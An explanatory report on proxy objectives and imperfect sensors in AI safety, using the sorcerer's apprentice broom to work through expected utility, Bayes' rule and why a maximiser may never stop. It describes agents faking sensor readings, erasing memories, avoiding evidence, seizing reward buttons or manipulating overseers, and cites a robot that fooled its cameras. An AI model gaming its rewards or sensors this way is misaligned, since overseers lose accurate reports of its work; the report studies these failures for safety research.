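# Proxy objectives and imperfect sensors: why a machine told to fill a cauldron may not stop

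## The broom, the cauldron and the terms needed to discuss them

A proxy objective is a quantity that a system pursues in place of the thing its designer wants. Designers settle for proxies because a program can only act on what it can compute, and it gets facts about the outside world, such as whether a room is clean, through sensors that sometimes err. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, a common teaching example is a magic broom ordered to fill a cauldron. The broom cannot directly observe whether the cauldron is full. It has a sensor and a degree of belief that the cauldron is full, and its behavior depends on which quantity its program maximizes.

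### The story and its use as a warning

Around AD 150 the Greek satirist Lucian told of a man who overhears an Egyptian priest's spell and uses it on a pestle. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe turned the story into a ballad in 1797, which the composer Carl Loewe later set to music as *Der Zauberlehrling*. In the ballad, an apprentice alone in the sorcerer's house orders a broom to fetch river water for a bath. The tub fills, then every basin. He shouts at the broom to stand still, but he has forgotten the word that would turn it back into an ordinary broom. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves get up and carry water until the sorcerer returns and stops them.

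Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice and replaced the bath with a cauldron. Deems Taylor's spoken introduction, which Choisir un film's *Fantasia (1940)* reproduces, keeps Goethe's explanation that the apprentice has forgotten the formula that makes the broomstick stop. In both versions he can see that there is enough water. The broom carries water because the spell makes it do so. It has no goal of its own and cannot tell full from empty.

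Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the apprentice in an argument about computers. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. He argued that a machine can produce more than its maker put in, and cited checkers programs that outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He worried mostly about timing. People control machines by feedback, watching and then correcting them, and they cannot correct a machine in time if it works faster than they can watch. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. The apprentice might have drowned if he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's books. Likewise, the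 owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener drew another lesson from the same tale. He compared it with W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In both stories, the magic carries out the wish literally. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not a "colorful imitation" of it. Such an imitation would now be called a proxy objective. A quicker off switch would solve the timing problem, but it would help with a wrong purpose only if somebody noticed the error in time.

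The example took its present form in two talks from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the long-term safety of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the first, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), at Stanford. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave a later version at Google, and MIRI published the transcript in 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Both describe the broom as a program with a goal and a search procedure for reaching it. Goethe's broom keeps running because the apprentice forgets the word that stops it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their broom would keep running even without that mistake, because of what its program maximises.

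Yudkowsky conceded that arguing from *Fantasia* commits the fallacy of using fictional evidence. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the abridged transcript of his talk, he still calls the film's outcome plausible for a machine with this goal. The cartoon is therefore not evidence, and any support the example provides must come from its formal version.

### A score of one or zero

Soares imagines Mickey writing the broom's program. Mickey starts with a scoring function, which economists and AI researchers call a utility function. It assigns a number to each way things might turn out:

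$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The program then runs through the actions open to the broom, predicts how high the score will be on average after each of them, and outputs an action that does well. In the notation of Soares's slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, the broom's choice is

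$$\underset{a \in A}{\text{sorta-argmax}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\text{broom}} \mid a\right]$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions and $\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{broom}} \mid a]$ is the expected score if the broom takes action $a$. "Argmax" means the input that makes a quantity largest. The "sorta" is there because a real program may not have time to evaluate every action, so it takes the best one it can find with the resources it has. An agent that chooses actions this way is called a maximiser. Soares remarks that accurate prediction and smart search through actions are basically the whole problem of AI, and here we assume the broom can do both.

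The goal looks modest because no outcome scores above 1, and a second full cauldron would add nothing. MIRI's transcript of the Google talk contrasts this with a score that gives one point per bucket, which would plainly reward overfilling. Yudkowsky contrasts the cauldron goal with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A machine that obeyed that law strictly would have to manage everything within its reach, for as long as it could. Filling one cauldron seems instead to be a task, meaning a goal that an agent can fully meet with limited effort, in limited space and time.

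Both speakers deny that the broom's goal, as Mickey has written it, is a task, and they give two reasons. First, the score omits most of what Mickey cares about, such as keeping the workshop dry. Second, the program maximises an expected score under uncertainty, so it may have no point at which to stop. To judge either reason, a reader needs to know what an expected score is and how a machine comes to be uncertain.

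### Expected utility

The expected utility of a plan is the average score of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *AI*, Tom Chivers (2019) illustrates the idea with Odysseus, who wants to get home and also wants to hear the Sirens sing. Chivers gives him 10 points for reaching Ithaca, 0 for running aground and 1 more for hearing the song on the way.

An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate expected utility. Suppose Odysseus can plug his own ears with wax, along with his crew's, and be certain of getting home, which scores 10. Or he can have the crew tie him to the mast, which scores 11 if the ropes hold and 0 if they break. If the ropes hold with probability 0.95, the mast's expected utility is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, so he should choose the mast. If the probability is only 0.9, the expected utility falls to 9.9, and he should use the wax.

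For the broom the sum is shorter, because every outcome scores either 1 or 0:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{broom}} \mid a] = 1 \times P(\text{full} \mid a) + 0 \times P(\text{not full} \mid a) = P(\text{full} \mid a)$$

Mickey's score doesn't cover a half-full cauldron, so from here on anything short of full counts as 0. An action's expected score is then the probability that the cauldron will be full if the broom takes that action. This can be any value from 0 to 1, even though each outcome scores either 0 or 1. On Soares's slides, a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron ranks above a 99.9% chance.

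Yudkowsky defends describing a machine as having a utility function and probabilities with an argument from consistency. A traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for a ride at every step and end up where he began. According to the argument, agents that avoid this and similar forms of self-defeat behave as if they had a consistent utility function and consistent probabilities, whatever their inner workings. The conclusion covers only agents advanced enough to avoid such behaviour, and Yudkowsky adds that humans are wildly inconsistent and have no real utility functions. Whether the machines people build fit the description is an empirical matter, but the cauldron example assumes that the broom does.

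### State, reading and belief

This report distinguishes between state, reading and belief. The *state* is how the world is, for example that the cauldron is full. The *reading* is the sensor's measurement of the state. The *belief* is the probability the agent assigns to a state, given its readings and its memory of its actions. Belief here is a number that the program stores and updates, and the term implies nothing about an inner life.

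Readings and states come apart through sensor error, which can go in either direction. A camera may report "full" over a cauldron that is not full (a false positive), or fail to report "full" over one that is (a false negative). Knowing how often each error occurs, an agent can work out how far to trust a reading. The formula for doing so is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{reading}) = \frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{full}) \, P(\text{full})}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{full}) \, P(\text{full}) + P(\text{reading} \mid \text{not full}) \, P(\text{not full})}$$

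The numerator is the probability that the cauldron is full and the sensor gives this reading. The denominator adds to this the probability that the cauldron is not full and the sensor gives the same reading. The updated belief that the cauldron is full is the numerator's share of that total.

The whole discussion uses one set of numbers. The broom has poured water and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the cauldron being full. Its camera always reports "full" when the cauldron is full, and 5% of the time when it is not. Each further bucket halves the probability that the cauldron is not full. Without checking the camera, the broom would therefore go from 0.9 to 0.95 after one more bucket and to 0.975 after two.

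Now the broom looks, and the camera reports "full". Picture 1,000 brooms in this position. In 900 cases the cauldron is full, and all 900 cameras report "full". In the other 100 it is not, and 5 of those cameras report "full" anyway. That makes 905 "full" readings, of which 900 are correct:

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{"full"}) = \frac{1 \times 0.9}{1 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.9}{0.905} \approx 0.994$$

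The same calculation is quicker in odds. The broom starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cauldron is full. A "full" reading is twenty times as likely from a full cauldron as from one that is not full (1 against 0.05), so the odds rise to 180 to 1. The chance that the camera is wrong is now 1 in 181, or about 0.0055. This is the *residual doubt*, the probability that the task has failed although all readings indicate success. It is never zero, though one more bucket would halve it to about 0.0028.

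If the camera had reported "not full", the belief would have dropped from 0.9 to 0, since this camera never misses a full cauldron. Before looking, the broom assigns probability 0.905 to a "full" reading and 0.095 to a "not full" reading. The average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, this average always equals the starting belief. Looking at the camera can therefore change the belief a lot, but it cannot raise it on average, whereas pouring can because it changes the cauldron.

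These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A real camera would also sometimes miss a full cauldron. A real bucket of water would not halve every kind of doubt, because more water may not help at all if the worry is a large crack in the cauldron. The single update also doesn't show whether a second look would err independently of the first or repeat the same mistake.

### Two possible failures

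Proxy objectives can enter this example at more than one point. Mickey's score is already a proxy, since he wants more from the evening than a full cauldron. Wiener's essay describes a grimmer case of the same kind, in which a machine that has learned from war games wins a nominal victory on points but sacrifices national survival. A designer could add a second proxy to the cauldron example. Since a program has no direct access to the cauldron's state, the designer might find it easier to score the camera's reading, giving 1 point whenever it reports "full". The expected score would then be the probability of a "full" report. Before the broom has looked, this is 0.905, while the probability that the cauldron is full is 0.9. The difference, 0.005, is the probability that the cauldron is not full but the camera reports "full".

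Each way of scoring has its own suspected failure. A broom that maximises the probability of a full cauldron might never finish, because some doubt always remains. It might keep pouring, or keep re-checking a cauldron that has long been full (over-verification). A broom that maximises the reported success might alter the camera, or what the camera sees, so that the report is "full" whatever the cauldron holds (tampering).

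## A full cauldron, a belief that it is full, and a reading that says so

A programmer could turn the instruction "Make sure the cauldron is full" into at least three different scores. Let $F$ be the state in which the cauldron is full, $a$ the broom's action, and $b$ the probability the broom assigns to $F$ after acting and looking through its camera.

- The *state objective* is to maximise $P(F \mid a)$, the probability that the cauldron is full.
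- The *belief objective* is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[b \mid a]$, the broom's later belief, averaged over the readings it might get.
- The *reading objective* is to maximise $P(\text{"full"} \mid a)$, the probability that the camera reports "full".

Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish between a full cauldron, the belief that it is full, and a sensor reading of "full", because the three usually occur together. Someone who runs a bath wants water in the tub, and once it is full, they also see and believe that it is. But if the broom can change its camera's input without filling the cauldron, achieving one of these objectives may not achieve the others.

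### One bucket against one picture

Before its first look, the broom thinks the cauldron is full with probability 0.9. It has time for one action before the camera takes a reading. It can stop, pour another bucket, or hold a picture of a full cauldron in front of the lens. We assume that the picture always fools the camera and that the broom remembers holding it up.

| Action | Probability that the cauldron is full | Average later belief | Probability of a "full" reading |
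|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| Pour another bucket | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9525 |
| Hold up the picture | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

After the bucket, there is still a 0.05 chance that the cauldron is not full. The camera wrongly reports "full" in 5% of those cases, which adds 0.0025 to the last column. The picture adds no water, so the first column is unchanged.

A broom with the state objective pours the bucket, while a broom with the reading objective holds up the picture. The second broom would do the same even if it had time for ten buckets, because they would raise the chance of a "full" reading only to about 0.9999. It is not deceived by the picture and still puts the chance of a full cauldron at 0.9, but it maximises the chance of a "full" reading.

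The choice depends on how good the picture is. If the camera reports "full" only 90% of the time when it sees the picture, the broom with the reading objective also chooses the bucket. With one bucket available, it chooses the picture only if the picture works more than 95.25% of the time. Without the picture, both brooms pour, so someone who had only watched them work without one could not tell which objective either broom had.

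### Why faking the view does not raise an honest belief

The two middle columns of the table are identical, and they would be identical with any other numbers. If the broom takes action $a$ and then gets reading $r$, Bayes' rule moves its belief to $P(F \mid r, a)$. It expects that reading with probability $P(r \mid a)$. Its average later belief is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid a] = \sum_r P(r \mid a)\, P(F \mid r, a) = \sum_r P(F, r \mid a) = P(F \mid a)$$

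The middle step uses the definition of conditional probability. The last step adds up the probabilities of the cauldron being full and the sensor giving each possible reading, which gives the total probability that the cauldron is full.

For a broom that stops and looks, this is the average of 0.9 from the earlier camera example. Putting up the picture also leaves the average at 0.9, because the camera then reports "full" whether or not the cauldron is full. The reading carries no information, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Similarly, a driver who glues the needle of the fuel gauge to "full" and remembers doing so does not come to believe that the tank is full.

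So the belief objective and the state objective rank actions identically for a broom that remembers what it did and plans with the same probabilities it later updates with. Checking the cauldron is still useful when the result can change what the broom does next, since the broom can go back to the river if the reading is "not full".

### Two ways to break the equality

Suppose that the broom can hold up the picture and then erase its memory of having done so. Later it sees "full", takes this for an ordinary reading, and believes with probability 0.9945 that the cauldron is full. Because the broom can predict this, the plan "hold up the picture and forget" scores 0.9945 on the belief objective and beats the bucket's 0.95, although the chance of a full cauldron is still 0.9. On the state objective the same plan scores 0.9, no better than stopping. The proof fails here because the broom has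 forgotten $a$ and updates as if it had merely stopped, so its later belief is no longer $P(F \mid r, a)$.

A broom that could write to its own memory could take an even shorter route and set the stored number to 1. Its belief would be as open to tampering as a gauge. An objective defined on belief is therefore only as reliable as the safeguards on the agent's memory and on how it updates its beliefs.

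The other exception does not require forgetting. A designer who worries that the broom will never be sure enough might award 1 point if the broom's final belief is at least 0.95 and nothing otherwise. The average belief then no longer determines the score, because a belief of 0.9945 earns no more than 0.95, and a belief of 0.94 earns nothing.

If the broom starts with a belief of 0.9 that the cauldron is full, stopping without looking earns nothing. Looking earns the point 90.5% of the time, although it adds no water. Pouring one bucket without looking would raise the belief to exactly 0.95 and secure the point, but the broom would then do better to leave the camera off. The same is true of a broom that starts at 0.96, because it already has its point. If it looks, there is a 3.8% chance that the camera reads "not full", in which case its belief drops to zero and it loses the point. The score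 therefore gives the broom a reason to avoid the evidence that would send it back to the river.

This objective can even favour a worse camera. Suppose the broom can only look at the cauldron, but can choose which camera to use. A camera that wrongly reports "full" for 47% of unfilled cauldrons will show "full" 94.7% of the time, and each such reading raises the belief just above 0.95. With the good camera, the belief reaches 0.95 only 90.5% of the time. No camera can raise this figure above 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%, because the belief after looking must still average 0.9, but the broom gets closest to that limit with a camera that is barely informative. A threshold on the plan's chance of success, $P(F \mid a) \geq 0.95$, is a different rule, and looking alone cannot meet it because the chance stays at 0.9.

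### From sensors to models of the world

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects its sensors to a coin and specifies heads, time keeps resetting until the sensors register heads. With a fair coin and a decent sensor, this is nearly as good as the coin actually landing heads.

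It is much worse for unlikely outcomes. Suppose the pump is connected to the broom's camera, which is pointed at a cauldron that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of filling by itself. In 100,000 runs, the cauldron would fill 100 times, and the camera would wrongly report "full" 4,995 times. The pump accepts any of these 5,095 futures, but the cauldron is full in only about 2% of them. As the desired outcome becomes less likely, sensor errors make up a larger share of the futures the pump accepts.

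That arithmetic is an application of the device, but Yudkowsky's essay has a different main point. In the essay, the user asks the pump to increase his mother's distance from the centre of a burning building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The score leaves out other things he cares about, such as her survival. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stresses that he was arguing about the complexity of human values, not about what a machine could predict or understand. One detail of the story does depend on a reading, though. The pump has a Regret Button, and it steers away from any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button. The designers had wanted a user with no regrets, but the pump only ensured that the button was not pressed.

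The reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, is similar to this button. It is a number that the program receives after it acts and learns from. Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals.

Dewey's alternative moves the scoring into the agent. Suppose a box in the workshop prints 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. A broom built to maximise the 1s it gets from the box will rewire the box if it can. Another broom might predict the result of each plan and score that prediction by the box's *present* rule. For this broom, rewiring is a poor plan, because it leaves the cauldron no fuller and the present rule gives no credit for a rewired box. Dewey calls such an agent an observation-utility maximiser.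 Its utility function covers the complete record of its actions and observations.

*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, objects that a function of this kind still takes in only what the agent can see, not what happens outside it. This is true, but the objection is weaker than it seems, because the record includes the broom's own actions. A well-chosen function can give no weight to a "full" reading that follows the entry "held up a picture". The broom still cannot give different scores to two worlds that leave it with identical records, and somebody still has to write the function that judges from the record whether the cauldron is full.

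Dewey did not expect designers to be able to write it all down in advance. His "value learners" hold many candidate utility functions and, as *Value learners and wireheading* explains, follow rules for updating the probability of each one as their record grows. For a record $h$, the score is

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

which is each candidate's verdict weighted by the probability that it is the right one. The designer's burden moves to the rules for $P(U \mid h)$. If Mickey's approval counts as evidence about what Mickey wants, the rules must also establish that approval means nothing after the broom has slipped him a potion that makes him approve of everything.

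Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses the record of observations to build a model, and illustrates this with his dogs. He cannot see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he cannot hear them, he believes that they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model, which he built from observations. Watching a film changes his observations but not his opinion of the dogs, because he knows that the film is make-believe.

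Hibbard's agent likewise first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its record $h$, and then computes utility from the model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states. If $u_q$ is replaced by the cauldron's score of 1 or 0, the sum reduces to $P(F \mid h, q)$, which is the broom's belief. Hibbard's proposal is therefore a belief objective, of the kind that the proof above shows to be harmless, because he computes the belief from a record that includes actions. He explicitly requires this, since without actions in the record the agent could not take account of having blocked its own view. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats that the utility must depend on the whole history, since the model does.

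Hibbard worked through a small case. The environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it guesses the third correctly. It also has a switch that, like the picture, replaces what it sees, in this case with values it chooses. The variables follow a fixed pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. He proves that an agent that has learned the right model leaves the switch alone, because using it would make the agent miss the breaks and guess worse.

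That result is a little stronger than what the cauldron example shows. If the hidden variable is true with probability $p$, the agent's best guess earns $\max(p, 1-p)$ on average, so it loses points by not knowing the value. The broom doesn't have to guess, so once it has nothing left to do, it neither gains nor loses by covering its camera. Hibbard similarly concedes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model has no further reason to keep looking. He also says that he offers examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

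### Pointing at the cauldron

All this assumes that something in the broom's model represents the cauldron. Mickey has to write the utility function before the broom has learned its model, so he cannot refer to a variable inside it. Hibbard proposes that he instead write a description, in words, pictures or any other form, which the agent later matches to some structure in the model. In Hibbard's small example, the description is "the variable that is not observed". A description could match nothing, or several things at once. Hibbard accepts that the method will fail in arbitrary environments, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work there.

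Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, treats this matching as an open problem. Suppose a teacher shows an AI strawberries through a webcam. The teacher means that something that *caused* these pixels is a strawberry. The AI could equally learn that pixels arranged like this are a strawberry, and meet its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky would accept as a first solution an algorithm that can learn either kind of concept and can fool its own senses, but demonstrably pursues the real strawberry.

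More examples of the same sort will not settle which concept the AI learns. Suppose Mickey trains the broom on 1,000 cauldrons, labeled with the camera's reports. As before, 900 are full, and the camera reports "full" for those and for 5 of the others. The rule "the cauldron is full" matches 995 of the labels, while the rule "the camera reports 'full'" matches all 1,000. A learning method that looks for the best fit would therefore prefer the camera rule, even though it is the wrong one.

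Mickey could have somebody inspect each cauldron by hand and press a button when it is full. This removes the five errors, but the AI could now learn the concept "whatever makes the inspector press the button" instead of "full cauldron". Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, calls this the problem of "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". Both concepts fit every training case, but an AI that learned the one about the button might study the inspector's psychology and find some other way to get it pressed.

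Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, shows why the difference may stay hidden until late. In its example, an AI is supposed to put an apricot on a plate, and an observer presses a reward button on seeing one there. The AI might instead fool the observer with fake apricots, seize the button, change how a press registers, or take over the reward signal. The page turns this into a toy problem. During training, a limit on the AI's actions keeps certain variables in its environment at zero, and while they are at zero, the AI gets reward exactly when there is an apricot on the plate. Later the limit is removed, and some settings of those variables yield reward more easily, without any apricot. The expected result is that the AI earns its reward with apricots at first and by the easier route afterwards, though the page notes that the problem was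 untested.

The designer can try to make the AI identify the apricot among the causes of its sense data, and keep pursuing it as its powers grow. Alternatively, the designer can use an extra warning signal to penalise fake successes during training, then switch the signal off and hope that the AI has learned not to interfere. Yudkowsky thinks the second approach is easier to try, but suspects that it might teach the AI only to refrain from interfering itself. Suppose that Mickey's rival hangs the picture in front of the camera. A broom that has only learned not to fake readings may accept the report, because it faked nothing, whereas a broom that cares about the cauldron has a reason to take the picture down.

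In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a real case he heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot instead held the block so that it looked slotted to the cameras but was far away. Christiano thinks the researchers fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its own joints, though he says the case does not show the full difficulty. The fix worked because the robot could not put its arm in one position while its joint sensors reported another. *Environmental goals* says that designers have to assume a more capable agent will eventually be able to interfere with any extra channel too.

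Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about what to do next. He feels hopeless about getting an AI to extend a concept such as "burrito" to new cases in the way people intended. He would instead define the goal through a process that somebody can run, so that a burrito is whatever a given evaluator would call a burrito if it had enough time. For the cauldron, "full" would mean what a careful inspector would conclude after a long enough inspection. The task would then be to build a good enough inspector instead of finding the right variable in the broom's model. Christiano is optimistic about building one, though he expects it to require solving several big research problems.

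## Why no reading makes the broom stop

Suppose that Mickey has solved the problem of pointing at the cauldron. The broom now has the state objective, so it gains nothing by holding a picture in front of the lens. There is still an argument that this broom would keep working long after a person would have put the bucket down. It has five premises:

1. The broom ranks plans by their probability of success.
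2. That probability never reaches 1.
3. Whatever the broom has done so far, some further action would raise it.
4. Nothing in the broom's objective counts against acting.
5. The broom can find such actions and carry them out.

The premises imply that the broom uses up all its water, time and tools. If a plan ends while the broom still has any of these left, a longer plan has a higher probability of success (premise 3) and ranks higher overall (premises 1 and 4). The broom can find that longer plan and carry it out (premise 5), so it never settles on the shorter one.

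Premise 3 requires premise 2, because no action could raise the probability if it reached 1. But premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. For example, a student who has handed in an exam may be unsure of having passed and have no way left to improve the odds.

In the running example, where each bucket halves an initial doubt of 0.1, the probability of success after $n$ more buckets is

$$P(F \mid n \text{ buckets}) = 1 - \frac{0.1}{2^n}$$

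The broom's estimate of the probability that the cauldron is full rises with every bucket but never reaches 1. Soares argues in MIRI's transcript that a broom with resources to spare will always look for ways to raise that probability a little.

Premise 1 describes an idealised agent common in theoretical work. *General agents contain world models* (2025), for example, defines an optimal goal-conditioned agent as one that maximises the probability of achieving each goal it receives. Premise 4 holds here only because the score Mickey wrote leaves out effort, time and damage, which he could have included.

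### A planner with no best plan

Computer scientists encountered the first three premises decades ago, when writing planning programs for robots with unreliable tools. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes one such program, C-BURIDAN. In the paper's example, a robot has to paint a widget, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and then notify its supervisor. Painting works 95% of the time. The chance that the widget is painted rises to 99.75% after a second coat and to about 99.99% after a third.

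Another coat always raises the probability of success, so no number of coats is best. Draper and colleagues remark that in many cases no finite plan has the highest probability of success, because repeating an unreliable action always helps. For the broom, this means that "argmax" has no answer if plans can be any length. If the broom has time for only 50 buckets, a best plan exists, and it uses all 50.

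C-BURIDAN avoids the difficulty by returning the first plan it finds whose probability of success meets a threshold set by the user, rather than maximising that probability. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts a widget plan that succeeds with probability 0.9215, although more paint would improve it. The threshold is part of how the paper defines a planning problem, and the paper does not discuss robots that refuse to stop. It does name the lack of any notion of plan cost as the main limitation of its representation. C-BURIDAN satisfies premise 4, but it stops because it does not satisfy premise 1.

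### Cromwell's rule

The usual defence of premise 2 is Cromwell's rule, which says that only statements that are true or false as a matter of logic should get a probability of exactly 1 or 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives this a probability of 0 will stay unmoved even if an army of astronauts brings back samples of the cheese.

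Under Bayes' rule, each reading multiplies the odds that the cauldron is full by some number, which was 20 for a "full" reading from the broom's camera. A belief of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, and finite odds stay finite however many times they are multiplied by 20. A single reading could make the broom certain only if its camera *never* reported "full" over an unfilled cauldron. But the broom would also have to be certain that its camera never made this error, and Cromwell's rule applies to that belief too, because it is about the physical world.

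(The example camera does break the rule in the other direction, since a "not full" reading takes the belief all the way to 0.)

Premise 2 holds for an agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly and starts with sensible probabilities. But real programs store numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose the broom rounds to three decimal places. Two "full" readings with independent errors raise its probability that the cauldron is full to 0.9997, which it stores as 1.000. No further action can raise the stored number. If the program chooses "do nothing" whenever plans tie, the broom halts, with the cauldron very probably full.

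This is a counterexample to premise 2 as a claim about all machines, but it is a fragile way to make a machine stop. It depends on how the program breaks ties, since one that picked at random among equally good plans might pour another bucket or flood the workshop. It also prevents the broom from correcting a mistake. Once the broom's belief that the cauldron is full is exactly 1, Bayes' rule returns 1 for any reading that a full cauldron could produce, and for any other reading the result is undefined, because the formula divides 0 by 0.

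The stopping point also depends on the number format. If the broom pours without looking and stores its belief that the cauldron is full as a standard 64-bit number, that belief reaches 1 after 51 buckets. If it instead stores the probability that the cauldron is not full, it can register a benefit from more than a thousand buckets using the same 64 bits, because computers can represent numbers very close to 0 much more finely than numbers very close to 1. A programmer who made that change to improve accuracy would also remove the broom's reason to stop after 51 buckets.

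### Being in a state and knowing it

Premise 2 is easy to confuse with a simpler and worse argument, that a machine can never halt because it can never know that it has succeeded. In fact, programs with stopping conditions halt every day. A puzzle from 2013 takes up this argument by supposing that the programmer asks only for success with probability 0.99. It may seem that the machine must then make sure that its probability really is 0.99, then make sure of *that*, and so on without end.

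The program can stop without knowing that it has met the halting condition. An instruction such as "if the stored belief is at least 0.99, stop" only compares two numbers, so the program needs no beliefs about its beliefs to carry it out. A thermostat turns off the heating at 20 degrees in the same way.

Residual doubt alone is therefore not enough to keep a machine running. The broom described by the five premises continues because another plan scores higher than stopping and no line in its program makes it stop. Adding such a line would make it a different kind of machine, one that no longer simply picks the plan most likely to succeed.

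### A camera that may be stuck

So far the camera's errors have been independent, so a broom could remove nearly all its doubt by looking again. Real sensors also fail in ways that repeat. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the camera is stuck and will report "full" whatever is in front of it. Otherwise it works as before, with an independent 5% chance of a false "full" at each look.

If the cauldron is full, every reading is "full". If it is not, the broom gets $n$ "full" readings in a row either because the camera is stuck, with probability 0.001, or because a working camera has made $n$ errors, with probability $0.999 \times 0.05^n$. Starting from a belief of 0.9, Bayes' rule gives

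$$P(F \mid n \text{ "full" readings}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,(0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.05^n)}$$

| "Full" readings in a row | Belief if the camera cannot stick | Belief if it may be stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9945 | 0.9944 |
| 2 | 0.99972 | 0.9996 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.99988 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.99989 |

The first look is almost as informative as before. After the third, about 89% of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the camera is stuck, and more looks cannot reduce that part. As $n$ grows, $0.05^n$ goes to zero and the belief approaches 0.9/0.9001, which is just under 0.99989. Even after a million "full" readings, the broom would still assign a probability of about 1 in 9,000 to the cauldron being unfilled.

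Repeated readings of the cauldron cannot distinguish a full cauldron from a camera stuck on "full", because both produce the same readings. The broom could test the camera by pointing it at an empty bucket, where a "not full" reading would prove that the camera was not stuck at that moment. But this test requires separate evidence that the bucket is empty, and the camera might stick on the way back to the cauldron.

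A maximiser at this ceiling has reason to try other means. One more bucket halves the doubt, to about 1 in 18,000. Adding a second camera, also with a 0.1% chance of being stuck, reduces the doubt to about 1 in 9 million if both cameras report "full" many times and they stick independently. If there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that a power surge has jammed both at once, the doubt falls only to about 1 in 800,000. A third camera on the same circuit would barely change that, so the broom would need a camera with a separate power supply.

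Other doubts don't involve cameras. The broom's memory chip may have recorded a bucket that the broom never poured. MIRI's transcript also mentions that the cauldron may have a leak, or that "full" may require water slightly above the brim. The last doubt is about what the goal means, and the broom can account for it only by pouring until the cauldron is full under either definition.

### When a check is worth making

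Looking does not, on average, raise the broom's belief that the cauldron is full, so a broom that will stop whatever it sees gains nothing by looking. A note in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the general principle that the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decisions made with it, minus that of the best decisions made without it. In the standard formal models this value is never negative, and it is zero if the information will never affect a decision.

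The widget robot clearly benefits from inspecting before it acts. There is a 0.3 chance that the widget is flawed, and at first every flawed widget also has a visible blemish. An inspection detects a blemish 90% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. This calculation leaves out the chance that the paint fails. Without an inspection, the robot's best plan is to assume that the widget is sound and ship it, which succeeds with probability 0.7. If it inspects first and rejects the widget when a blemish is reported, it fails only when a flawed widget passes inspection. That happens with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.97.

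The inspection has to come before the painting, because paint covers the blemish but leaves the flaw. If the robot inspects afterward, it learns nothing about the flaw, and the probability drops back to 0.7. Draper and colleagues note that repeating the inspection before painting helps. If the errors are independent, a second inspection raises the probability to 0.997. Inspection helps in these plans because the robot can do something else when the report is bad.

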